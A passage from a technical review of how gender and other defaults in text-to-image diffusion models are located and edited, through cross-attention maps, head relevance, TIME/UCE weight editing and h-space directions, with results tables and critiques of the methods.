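Here ε_guided is the usual prediction with guidance, λ sets the strength, and ᾱ depends on how much noise remains. The gradient ∇E points in the direction that increases the overlap most. Since the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, adding the gradient to the prediction pushes the latent toward less overlap. The table gives the averages for gender.

| Method | Risk difference | Overlap of maps |
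|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 |
| Editing h-space | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Fair Diffusion nearly balanced the images but increased the overlap. The increase occurred for 19 of the 20 occupations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. BiasMap cut the overlap by 41 percent but left most of the skew. A risk difference of 0.59 corresponds to a gender split of about 80 to 20, and 0.48 to about 74 to 26. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced outputs don't imply fairness inside the model, and recommend combining BiasMap with a method that balances the outputs.

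Some of the reported averages don't match the results for individual occupations. For race, the summary gives an overlap of 0.414 for the unedited model and 0.438 for Fair Diffusion, but the figures for the 20 occupations average 0.441 for the unedited model. Someone may have swapped two digits. If so, Fair Diffusion left the overlap for race almost unchanged instead of raising it. For gender, the summary gives an overlap of 0.189 for the combination of Fair Diffusion and BiasMap, while the individual occupations average 0.303. The rise for gender under Fair Diffusion does match the detailed results.

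### Does the overlap measure bias?

Some overlap arises by chance. If two unrelated regions each cover 30 percent of an image, they share 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of it on average and together cover 51 percent. The expected IoU is about 0.09/0.51, or 0.18. The unedited model's IoU of 0.363 is clearly higher, so the maps for "gender" and the professions tend to fall in the same places.

The overlap could come from the prompt, which asks for "the face of" a worker, so a face probably takes up much of each picture. The map for "architect" should fall largely on the architect, and a map for "gender" should fall on the features that indicate gender, mostly in the face. The two would overlap even in a model that drew equal numbers of women and men. A map for "nose" or "age" might overlap with "architect" just as much. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report such a control, or a comparison with full-length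 pictures, where the face is a small part.

The attribution prompt contains "gender", not "male" or "female", so the map can't show which gender the model associates with a profession. A model that drew only male engineers and a model that drew only female engineers could produce identical overlaps.

If overlap measured a model's tendency to give a profession one gender, it should be higher for the professions with the largest skews. The results for individual occupations don't show this:

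| Occupation | Risk difference for gender | Overlap with "gender" |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 0.02 | 0.434 |
| Musician | 0.24 | 0.466 |
| Athlete | 0.32 | 0.487 |
| Mechanic | 0.88 | 0.175 |
| Firefighter | 0.98 | 0.353 |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.404 |

Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.3. With so few occupations, this is indistinguishable from zero, but it gives no sign of the expected positive relationship. Mechanics have one of the largest skews and an overlap at the level of chance. Chakraborty and colleagues use journalists as an example of a hidden bias, because the images are balanced and the overlap is high. An equally good explanation is that the overlap has little to do with which gender the model draws. (Their text presents the 0.02 as a figure for race, but it is the figure for gender; for race, journalists score 0.98.)

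Their appendix defends the measure in two ways. One test checks whether the "gender" map is in the right place, apparently by having a classifier identify the person's gender from only part of the image. The classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time when it saw the top 30 percent of pixels, the share used in the main experiments. But it also did well on the rest of the picture, and when the region shrank to about the top 25 percent, it did equally well on the pixels inside and outside the region. This suggests that the map leaves out many pixels that also reveal gender. The test also doesn't involve the profession map, so it can't explain why the two maps overlap.

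The other test compares the map for "race" with maps for eight other words. Words that CLIP's text encoder considers closer to "race" overlapped with it more. "Ethnicity" had an overlap of 0.40, "nationality", "skin" and "religion" about 0.33, and "language" 0.25. Some of this follows from the method, because the keys are computed from CLIP's embeddings, so words with similar embeddings tend to get similar keys and similar maps. The results are also a problem for the main argument. The average overlap between "race" and a profession was at least 0.41, and for firefighters it was 0.57. If these figures are comparable with the 0.40 for "ethnicity", the higher overlap is probably because "firefighter" names the main subject of the picture and so attracts attention to the face, not because the model ties "race" more closely to "firefighter" than to "ethnicity".

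The results by layer support the same conclusion, because the overlap with "gender" is lowest in the layers that give the most reliable maps. For the five occupations that Chakraborty and colleagues examined in detail, the overlap was highest in the layers with 64 by 64 positions, at 0.35 to 0.48. In the layers with 16 by 16 positions, it was only 0.15 to 0.19 in the shrinking half of the U-Net, about what chance would give, and 0.24 to 0.29 in the enlarging half. The team concludes that the network partly separates gender from profession in the middle and joins them again later. But Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found that the 16 by 16 layers give by far the most accurate maps. Used alone, these layers matched hand-drawn outlines of objects with an IoU of 0.57 on the COCO captions, compared with 0.26 for the 64 by 64 layers.

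BiasMap's results are the strongest evidence against treating overlap as the source of the skew. The method removed more than half of the overlap above the chance baseline of 0.18, but the model still drew about three people of one gender for every one of the other. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves say that CLIP mostly controls each group's share. If so, separating the maps in the denoiser doesn't address the main cause.

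Balanced outputs can still hide a bias, simply because adding gender words to the prompt doesn't change the model. As with a service that rewrites its users' prompts, the old default returns when the words are missing. The rise in overlap under Fair Diffusion may also come from the added words, since the encoder mixes "female" into the embedding of "engineer", which gives the model an explicit instruction about the face. Testing the model again with prompts that don't specify gender would reveal the remaining default more directly than the maps do.

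### Attention and causes

An attribution map shows where image positions gave weight to a word, but it leaves out the word's value vector, which also affects what those positions received. In the earlier worked example, a position in the doctor's face gave "doctor" a weight of 0.665, and the value was (0, 4). Changing the value to (0, −4) would reverse what the face receives from the word, but the weight at that layer would stay at 0.665. If a default assumption about gender lies in the value vector, the map for "doctor" can therefore look the same whether the doctor is a man or a woman. In the rusty shovel experiment, which used a real model, the shed changed from rusty to wooden while the attention weights stayed fixed, so the change must have come through the values.

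With OVAM, attention is even weaker evidence of cause. The word "gender" wasn't in the prompt when the model made the image, so it can't have caused any of the image's features. The map shows which image positions would have matched the word if it had been there, which may help to locate features related to gender.

Attention can also be high for a word that makes almost no difference. In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a prompt that named both a laptop and a mouse. DAAM strongly highlighted the mouse for the word "mouse", but deleting that word hardly changed the image, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. DAAM had correctly matched the word to the object, but the model seems to add a mouse to images of laptops by default.

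Zawar and colleagues measure a word's contribution by what it does to the denoiser's prediction. They add noise to an image, let the model predict that noise with and without the text, and compare the two predictions:

i(y; x) = ½ ∫ E ‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα

Here y is the text, x_α is the image at noise level α, and the integral adds up the differences over all noise levels. If the text doesn't change the predictions, it contributes no information. For two words, the method splits the total information into what each contributes alone, what they contribute only together, and what they both contribute, called redundancy. "Laptop" and "mouse" have high redundancy in the region of the mouse.

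The same measure can detect a default about gender. If a model depicts doctors as men by default, the word "male" should add little to "doctor", and the redundancy should be high. Zawar and colleagues combined 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and scaled the results from 0 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". "Plumber" also scored higher with "male" (0.605 against 0.038), while "teacher" scored higher with "female" (0.419 against 0.098). For "judge", the two scores were nearly equal. Unlike the overlap in BiasMap, these scores show which gender the model associates more strongly with an occupation, and the associations match familiar stereotypes.

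These numbers are still rough. Each seems to come from a single image, so another seed might change it considerably. The calculation also uses BERT, a separate language model, to estimate how common each word is. Some of the difference between "male" and "female" could therefore come from BERT, but that can't easily explain why doctors and teachers lean in opposite directions. Zawar and colleagues also didn't count how often the model draws each gender when the prompt leaves it open, so it is unknown how well redundancy predicts the default.

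DAAM also hides the order of events, because it sums attention over all steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) kept a separate map for each step, using 60 prompts and 16 seeds with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In its example of a bird on a branch, the maps were broad and changed a lot in the early steps, then changed little near the end. Attention to the face in the last steps could therefore reflect fine detail added long after the model had settled the person's gender. Xiao and Legrady caution that attention doesn't fully explain how the model works. They also worried that users of their software would take the maps as proof of cause, and told participants in their small trial to treat the maps as summaries of attention.

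### Which heads respond to a concept

DAAM also treats all heads alike, although different heads may respond to different things. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, measured what each of the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 responds to. They chose 34 concepts, such as colour, animals and material, with ten example words for each, and generated 2,100 varied images in 50 steps each. At every step, each head compared the image with one word from every concept, much as OVAM does, and the concept with the most attention gained one point for that head. After 105,000 comparisons per head, each concept had a list of 128 scores, called its head relevance vector. Counting points instead of adding up attention stops heads with extreme weights from dominating the result.

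Park and colleagues then tested whether these heads affect the image. They multiplied a head's attention weights for the words of the prompt by −2, which reverses and doubles its contribution, and repeated this for more and more heads. For an object made of copper, the copper disappeared after they altered the 11 heads with the highest scores for material. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads instead, it remained visible until they had altered 71. To compare orderings, they measured how much faster the concept faded when they started from one end of the list than from the other. The gap averaged 10.1 for their ordering over six concepts and 0.6 for random orderings. Unlike a heat map, this experiment provides causal evidence, because it changed the model and observed the result.

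Adjusting the heads can also correct a wrong default about a word's meaning. Stable Diffusion often draws a plant when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues strengthened the heads for colour and weakened those for plants when the model processed that word. Across ten ambiguous prompts, this and similar changes reduced misreadings from 63 percent to 16 percent.

Nobody has shown that any of these heads determine a person's gender. The 34 concepts include people, facial features and places, but not gender or race, and "man", "woman" and "doctor" all fall under the concept of people. The tests that measured how fast a concept faded also didn't cover people. Park and colleagues show how to add concepts, so someone could find the heads that respond most to gender words and alter them while the model generates "a photo of a doctor". If the share of women changed more than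 it did after altering random heads, those heads would contribute to the default. If it didn't, the gender may come from elsewhere, such as the self-attention layers.

Choosing heads can also make the maps slightly more accurate. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged only the 30 heads with the highest scores for animals. On 100 images of animals, the resulting maps had an IoU of 0.777 with outlines from a segmentation program, compared with 0.754 for DAAM and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads. The improvement over DAAM is fragile, since at the same threshold 20 heads gave 0.700 and 40 gave 0.741, both worse than DAAM. The team also picked the number 30 using the same images on which it reported the result.

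For a prompt about "a mouse and other office objects", the model generated both a live mouse and a computer mouse, and DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The heads for animals highlighted only the live mouse, and the heads for electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. Separate maps like these might show whether "doctor" affects the person, the clothing or the room, but apart from this one picture, the 2026 experiments covered only animals.

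All these methods rely on separate cross-attention layers, which newer transformers such as FLUX.1 don't have. *ConceptAttention* (2025) adapts the idea to these models by adding a token for each concept of interest and passing it through the model's own attention layers. The added tokens receive information from the image but send none back. The method then compares each concept's output vector with that of each image patch, instead of using the attention weights. The concepts don't have to be in the prompt, so a researcher could add "male" and "female" and see which patches resemble each. As with OVAM, though, the added words don't affect the picture, so finding out what made the doctor a man would require changing something that does.

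## Changing what a word looks like by editing cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion 1, everything the image takes from the prompt passes through the key and value matrices in cross-attention. With TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), Orgad and colleagues showed that rewriting these matrices can replace a default assumption. After their edit, the model draws blue roses when the prompt mentions only roses.

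### How TIME rewrites the matrices

TIME needs a source prompt that doesn't specify the attribute ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that does ("a pack of blue roses"). The text encoder turns both into embeddings, and TIME pairs each token of the source with the same token in the destination. It ignores the extra token "blue" because the encoder has already mixed some of the meaning of "blue" into the vector for "roses".

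Let c_i be the embedding of a source token and c_i* the embedding of its partner. In each cross-attention layer, the existing value matrix W turns c_i* into a target, v_i* = W c_i*. TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that sends c_i to this target without changing much else:

L(W′) = Σ ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + λ ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term measures how far the source tokens land from their targets. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and λ sets how heavily they count. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum, where I is the identity matrix:

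W′ = (λW + Σ v_i* c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_i c_iᵀ)⁻¹

TIME changes the key matrices in the same way. A formula gives the new matrices directly, so the method needs no training and no images. It edits all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2 percent of the model's parameters. The edit affects every image the model makes, because the keys and values depend only on the text.

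### Why an edit spreads to other words

The formula is easiest to understand for a single token whose embedding c has length 1. It then simplifies to

W′ = W + (v* − Wc)cᵀ / (1 + λ)

Multiplying by c shows that the word's projection moves 1/(1 + λ) of the way from its old position to the target. At λ = 0.1, the value Orgad and colleagues used in their main tests, this is about 91 percent. For any other word with an embedding u of length 1, the result is

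W′u = Wu + (c·u)/(1 + λ) · (v* − Wc)

The product c·u is the cosine similarity between the two words, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Editing one word therefore also moves the other, in proportion to their similarity. The similarities below are invented.

| Cosine similarity to the edited word | Movement, as a share of the full shift |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% |
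| 0.8 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0 | 0% |

Every affected word moves along the same vector, v* − Wc. If the edit turns dogs green, it also moves "puppy" towards green, which is desirable, but it has the same unwanted effect on "cat". TIME in effect adds a concept direction to the model's weights, and how far each word moves along it depends on the word's similarity to the edited word.

Real embeddings have lengths much greater than 1. For a single token of any length, the share of the shift that remains is ‖c‖²/(λ + ‖c‖²), so λ has little effect until it is comparable to the squared length. On a validation set of eight prompt pairs, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 lowered the success rate on related prompts only from 67.8 to 62.5 percent. With vectors of length 1, λ = 100 would have cut the shift to 1 percent.

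### The test on 104 prompt pairs

To test TIME, Orgad and colleagues used the 104 prompt pairs in their dataset, TIMED, that passed the screening described earlier. Each pair has five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that shouldn't. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the related prompts include "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", and the neighbours include "a cat" and "a wolf". The team generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to classify each as closer to the source or the destination description.

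| | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model, attribute named where wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt shows the new attribute | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts show it | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts stay as they were | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit usually works, and it carries over to most related prompts. But among images generated from neighbouring prompts, the share that CLIP matched to the unwanted attribute rose from 9.9 to 31.7 percent. This is a hard test, because those prompts were deliberately chosen to be close to the edited word. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed.

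Naming the attribute in the prompt still works better than the TIME edit. One likely reason is that image positions can attend directly to the token "blue" when it is in the prompt, while TIME keeps only the effect of "blue" on the other tokens.

Most of the effect comes from editing the value matrices. On the validation pairs, editing them alone gave a success rate of 59.8 percent on related prompts, compared with 67.8 percent for editing keys and values together. This fits the earlier concern that attribution maps leave out the values.

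### Editing the gender of professions

Orgad and colleagues wanted equal numbers of men and women in images of each profession, so they had to move the word only partway towards its target, rather than as far as possible, as when turning every rose blue. They edited 35 professions towards the less common gender, for example from "a CEO" to "a female CEO". For each profession, they searched for the λ that brought the images for "A photo of a [profession]" close to an even split. They then tested the model on five other wordings, such as "a CEO laughing".

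If the edit moves "CEO" only partway towards "female CEO", some seeds will give a woman and others a man.

| Profession | Women before the edit | Women after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% |
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Nurse | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% |
| Counselor | 55.2% | 34.4% |

The average risk difference across the 35 professions fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Farmers and housekeepers ended up close to balanced, but the skew for teachers and lawyers reversed, and counselors became less balanced. The balance for nurses hardly changed on the test wordings. A λ that suits one wording evidently doesn't suit them all, which agrees with the audits that found large differences between prompts.

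Explicit instructions still overrode the edited defaults. After edits towards men, prompts for "a female [profession]" produced women 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent before. After an edit to "physician", "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Images of surgeons and neurologists became more mixed in gender, although those words had not been edited.

Such spreading is a problem when editing many professions at once. Editing the model to show more female software developers also made it show more female CEOs, and professions with the same stereotypical gender affected one another most. The formula predicts this if their embeddings are close together. When Orgad and colleagues edited all 35 professions together with a single λ, the average risk difference fell only to 0.48. In a separate trial with 82 edits from TIMED, the edits succeeded 89 percent of the time, but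 only 47 percent of images for neighbouring prompts stayed as they were.

### Editing many concepts at once

TIME's penalty protects all directions in the embedding space equally, including those that no word uses. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_E ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′c_j − Wc_j‖²

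where E is the list of concepts to edit and P is the list to preserve. The solution has the same form as before:

W′ = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

If P contains only the coordinate axes of the embedding space, each with weight λ, the sum of c_j c_jᵀ over P becomes λI and the formula becomes TIME's. Adding "teacher" to P helps keep teachers as they are while the method changes doctors.

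For a profession, UCE doesn't aim at one marked prompt. It sets the target to v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p), where the a's are embeddings of attribute words such as "male" and "female", and the α's are adjustable strengths. It finds those strengths by repeated sampling:

1. Generate images for every profession on the edit list and let CLIP estimate the share of each gender.
2. Move any profession within 5 percentage points of its goal to the preserve list.
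3. Adjust the strengths for the others according to how far they are from the goal, edit the matrices and start again.

UCE therefore depends on an output audit to find out how large each edit should be.

Gandikota and colleagues then generated 250 images per profession. The table shows the deviation from an even split, which equals the risk difference.

| | Unedited | TIME | TIME with a preserve list | UCE |
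|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average of all professions | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The preserve list alone accounts for more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME. UCE still made a few nearly balanced professions less balanced, including counselors. Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. For bakers in the unedited model, Gandikota and colleagues report a deviation of 0.81, while Orgad and colleagues report 0.13, probably because they used different prompts.

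UCE can also handle attributes with more than two values. The team edited professions towards a mix of racial groups, but judged the results only by eye because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable. They also found that editing one attribute can bring in a default for another. The model drew men in 48 of 100 images of "a black person" but in 96 of 100 images of "a native american person", so pushing "doctor" towards "native american" could make the doctors more often male. Adding "successful" to "person" also raised the share of images showing men from 50 to 88 percent.

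### Finding concepts in the matrices themselves

TIME and UCE start from a change somebody wants and calculate new matrices. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked instead for concepts that the original matrices already contain. They combined each head's value matrix with the output matrix that follows it, which gives a single matrix from text embeddings to image features. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple components:

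W_OV = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each component responds to one direction u_i in the text embedding, multiplies that response by a strength σ_i, and writes the result along one direction v_i in the image features. To find the components for a concept, the team compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged each prompt's token embeddings into one vector and calculated

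σ_i (c_concept·u_i − c_base·u_i)

A large value means the component passes on much of the difference between the prompts. The team ranked the components of all heads by this value and kept the top 10 or 20 percent. Multiplying their strengths by zero should remove the concept, and multiplying them by more than 1 should exaggerate it.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, images made with only the Van Gogh components showed his patterns without a scene, and the neon components produced glowing outlines. But the nudity components produced whole human figures, so for some concepts the method doesn't separate an attribute from the thing that has it. A gender concept might behave the same way, since features such as hair and face shape belong to a person. Related styles also shared components, with Van Gogh and Monet overlapping more than unrelated concepts did.

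Bae and colleagues removed the top 20 percent of nudity components from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found nudity in 4.2 percent of images, down from 25.0 percent before the edit. With UCE, the figure was 8.1 percent. Removing components worked better than UCE on four of seven sets of prompts and worse on the other three.

This is causal evidence that the components carry the concept. But a fifth of all components is a large part of the model's text pathway, and removing more than 30 percent damaged images in general. The team compared their method with other removal methods, but not with deleting a random set of components of the same size. They tested styles, lighting and nudity, not gender or ethnicity. The same calculation would work for "a doctor" and "a female doctor", but it would find the components that respond to the word "female", which may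 not be the ones that make the unspecified doctor a man.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that someone can override a default at the place they edited. It doesn't prove that the default originates there. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for profession and one for maleness, and one row of the value matrix turns them into a number that is positive for men. Two models could then produce the same male default in different ways:

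| | Embedding of "doctor" | Row of the value matrix | Result | Row after an edit | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| Model B | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |

In model A, the text encoder introduces the male lean for "doctor" and the matrix passes it on, while in model B the encoder is neutral and the matrix introduces the lean. With a target of 0 and λ close to zero, TIME's formula gives edited rows that remove the lean in both models, so counting images before and after the edit wouldn't distinguish the two models.

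Editing other parts of the model can also work. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits the text encoder and leaves cross-attention unchanged. On the TIMED pairs, its edits succeeded 98 percent of the time and carried over to 88 percent of images for related prompts. The figures for TIME in the same comparison were 83 and 64 percent. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself show where a default originates, since changing either part of the model can change the same defaults.

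A failed edit is equally hard to interpret. Orgad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of the text encoder, which took ten minutes per edit, did worse than TIME and often produced incoherent images. ReFACT later edited the text encoder successfully, which shows that the problem was the editing method rather than the location.

Research on language models supports this caution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J using causal tracing, which scrambles part of the input, then restores one part of the network at a time to see which restoration brings back the right answer. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing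 Provide Evidence for Localization?*, optimised edits to make a language model more truthful. Edits to 16 randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as edits to the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness.

Two studies of Stable Diffusion with overlapping teams also locate knowledge in different parts of the model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* used causal tracing and found that restoring a single cross-attention layer rarely brought back a scrambled object or style. Information was spread across many other layers of the U-Net, while in the text encoder only the first self-attention layer mattered. Edits worked in that layer but not in the encoder's other self-attention layers, so location does sometimes predict whether an edit will succeed. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image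 Generative Models*, instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two of the 16 layers was enough to remove an artist's style or update an outdated fact.

These findings are compatible because one experiment tests whether a single layer can repair an image when the rest still receive a scrambled prompt, while the other tests whether a few layers can change an image when the rest receive the original prompt. Neither experiment directly locates a default about gender. Most of their prompts named the object or style under study, whereas "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify a gender.

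Part of the gender default may come from before cross-attention. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) argues that the text embeddings already carry it, and reduces the skew by adding one fixed gender offset to the embeddings of many professions. But *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) also succeeds by steering cross-attention activations, so a successful edit at either point doesn't establish where the default originates.

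*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that edits to six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 weakened when the model was trained further, with all four training methods. The old default may have survived in parts of the model that the edits didn't change, but the model could also have relearned it from the new training images.

TIME relies on fixed word embeddings, but in newer transformers these change as the image forms, so it is less clear where to edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapts a related editing method to two such models. The paper switches off the keys and values in three layers at a time and measures how far the images drift from their captions. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the first three in FLUX. By layer 18, the vector for "doctor" may already contain information from the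 half-formed face, so an edit there could change that information as well as the word's meaning.

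## Directions in the bottleneck of the network

TIME and UCE change what words mean in the model. Other methods leave the words and the weights unchanged, and add a vector to the activations in the middle of the U-Net while the image forms. If adding a vector turns male doctors into female ones, it acts as a direction for gender at that point in the network. Researchers have found many such vectors, but a vector that changes an attribute doesn't show what the model's default for that attribute is.

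### The discovery of h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a place inside a trained diffusion model where a small change would alter one recognisable feature of the picture. Changing the activations at the bottleneck, which they named h-space, worked much better than changing the noisy image itself, which tends to distort the result. Their main models take no prompt, and each generates only one kind of subject, such as faces, dogs or churches.

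In their face model, the bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions with 512 numbers each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has 8 by 8 positions, but with 1,280 numbers each, or 81,920 in all, which is five times as many as in the latent. The bottleneck is narrow only in its number of positions. Each of the 64 positions covers a large area of the picture, which suits features like pose or gender better than fine texture. The activations also change from step to step, so Haas and colleagues define a point in h-space as the activations of all the steps together.

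Kwon and colleagues tried the same edits at other layers. The edits hardly changed the picture in the first six layers. They worked one layer before or after the bottleneck but were hard to tune there, and they severely damaged the picture in later layers.

Haas and colleagues showed more directly that the bottleneck carries gender. They generated two faces, then regenerated each from its original noise while swapping the bottleneck activations between them at every step. Gender and other broad features moved to the other picture, but the backgrounds did not. So in this model, gender passes largely through the bottleneck, and the skip connections probably carry much of the background.

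### Why the shift enters only half of the update

Kwon and colleagues used a sampler called DDIM, in which each step adds two parts:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

Here ε is the predicted noise, and α_t runs from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. P_t is the model's current estimate of the clean image. D_t adds back the slightly smaller amount of noise needed for the next step.

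Suppose an edit changes the predicted noise by Δε. The noise has a minus sign in P_t and a plus sign in D_t, so the two effects oppose each other. If α_t = α_{t−1}(1 − β_t), where β_t is small, the net change in the next image is

Δx_{t−1} = [√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)] / √(1 − β_t) · Δε

With α_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.01, the two roots are 0.700 and 0.707, so the image changes by only −0.007 Δε. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues put the shifted activation into the predicted clean image only:

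x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

With the same numbers, the image now changes by −0.71 Δε, about 100 times as much. The team calls this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. The network must run twice at every edited step, once with the shift and once without.

The formula covers only a single step, and the cancellation is less complete over many steps. A hundred changes of 0.007 in the same direction could add up to about 0.7. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation with random noise, which doesn't build up this way because it has no consistent direction. Haas and colleagues put their shifts into both parts and could still edit faces. In their experience, Asyrp makes an edit stronger but isn't necessary.

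### What Kwon and colleagues claimed for the space

Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to produce the shift for a smile. They subtracted CLIP's vector for "face" from its vector for "smiling face", and its vector for the original image from its vector for the edited one. They trained the network to make these two differences point the same way, with a penalty for unnecessary changes to the picture. Training took about 20 minutes on 1,000 images. They applied the shift only in the early, noisy part of generation, roughly the first half for a smile, because the broad content takes shape then.

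They reported that the same shift has the same effect on different images. A shift optimised for one face made other faces smile, and an average over 20 faces worked almost as well. They also found that the effects are linear. A larger multiple of the shift gives a broader smile, a negative multiple removes the smile, and adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" gives a face that is both. The quality of the pictures remained good even when the team added random vectors of the same size. The shifts are also roughly consistent across steps, so one vector averaged over all the edited steps gives similar results.

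Most of this evidence consists of example pictures, and the paper's appendix records exceptions. The averaged vector sometimes changed the hair slightly, and the shift at a given step differed more from the average as generation went on. In a model that draws a thousand kinds of object, no single vector fitted all pictures of oranges, because one orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations. The team therefore had to collect similar images before looking for a direction. Text-to-image models draw an even wider range of subjects. Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion to later work and warned that its bottleneck might have a different meaning.

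Later work partly supports the idea that directions are consistent across steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, added noise to 500 paintings by Van Gogh and 500 by Monet, and plotted their bottleneck activations. The two painters formed separate clusters at all four noise levels, but the same vector might not lead from one cluster to the other at every level. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) examined the directions themselves and found that they stay aligned through the middle and late steps. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) is more sceptical, and describes a diffusion model as having a separate latent space for every step.

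### Finding directions without labels

Asyrp relies on CLIP's representation of a smile, so CLIP's associations can affect the direction it finds. Haas and colleagues avoided this by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They generated many random faces with a model trained on photographs of celebrities, saved the bottleneck activations and calculated the components separately for each step. The two strongest components changed pose and gender, and others changed age and smile. Adding random vectors of the same length changed the faces little, and adding longer ones degraded the picture.

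Gender came out near the top because the model draws many men and many women. The analysis would work less well on images from a prompt with a strong default. If a share p of the people are women, and d is the distance between the average male and the average female activation, gender contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With equal shares, that is 0.25d². With 4 percent women, as for "A photo of a CEO", it is 0.038d², less than a sixth as much. If the model only draws men, gender contributes nothing, so the method is most likely to miss an attribute where the default is strongest. Using images from prompts with different defaults would help.

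Principal components mostly change the whole face. To find smaller changes, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the denoiser, a table of how much each number in the predicted noise changes when each number in the bottleneck changes slightly. The full table would have more than six billion entries for their model, so they used repeated multiplication to find the directions that change the predicted noise most, without writing the table out. Moving along these directions opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. Each direction was found from a single face but had similar effects on others. A mask could limit the search to one region.

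Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, change the noisy image and use the bottleneck only to measure the size of each change. If J is the Jacobian of the map from noisy image to bottleneck, a small change v in the image changes the bottleneck activations by Jv. They measure the size of the change by the length of Jv instead of the length of v, which geometers call using a pullback metric. Among changes v of equal length, those with the longest Jv become the directions for that image.

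These directions are local, meaning each applies at one point in the space of noisy images. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), from an overlapping team, describes that space as warped. A long edit therefore has to recalculate its direction along the way, and a direction for all images has to be averaged from many local ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* that this averaging fails for many interesting attributes.

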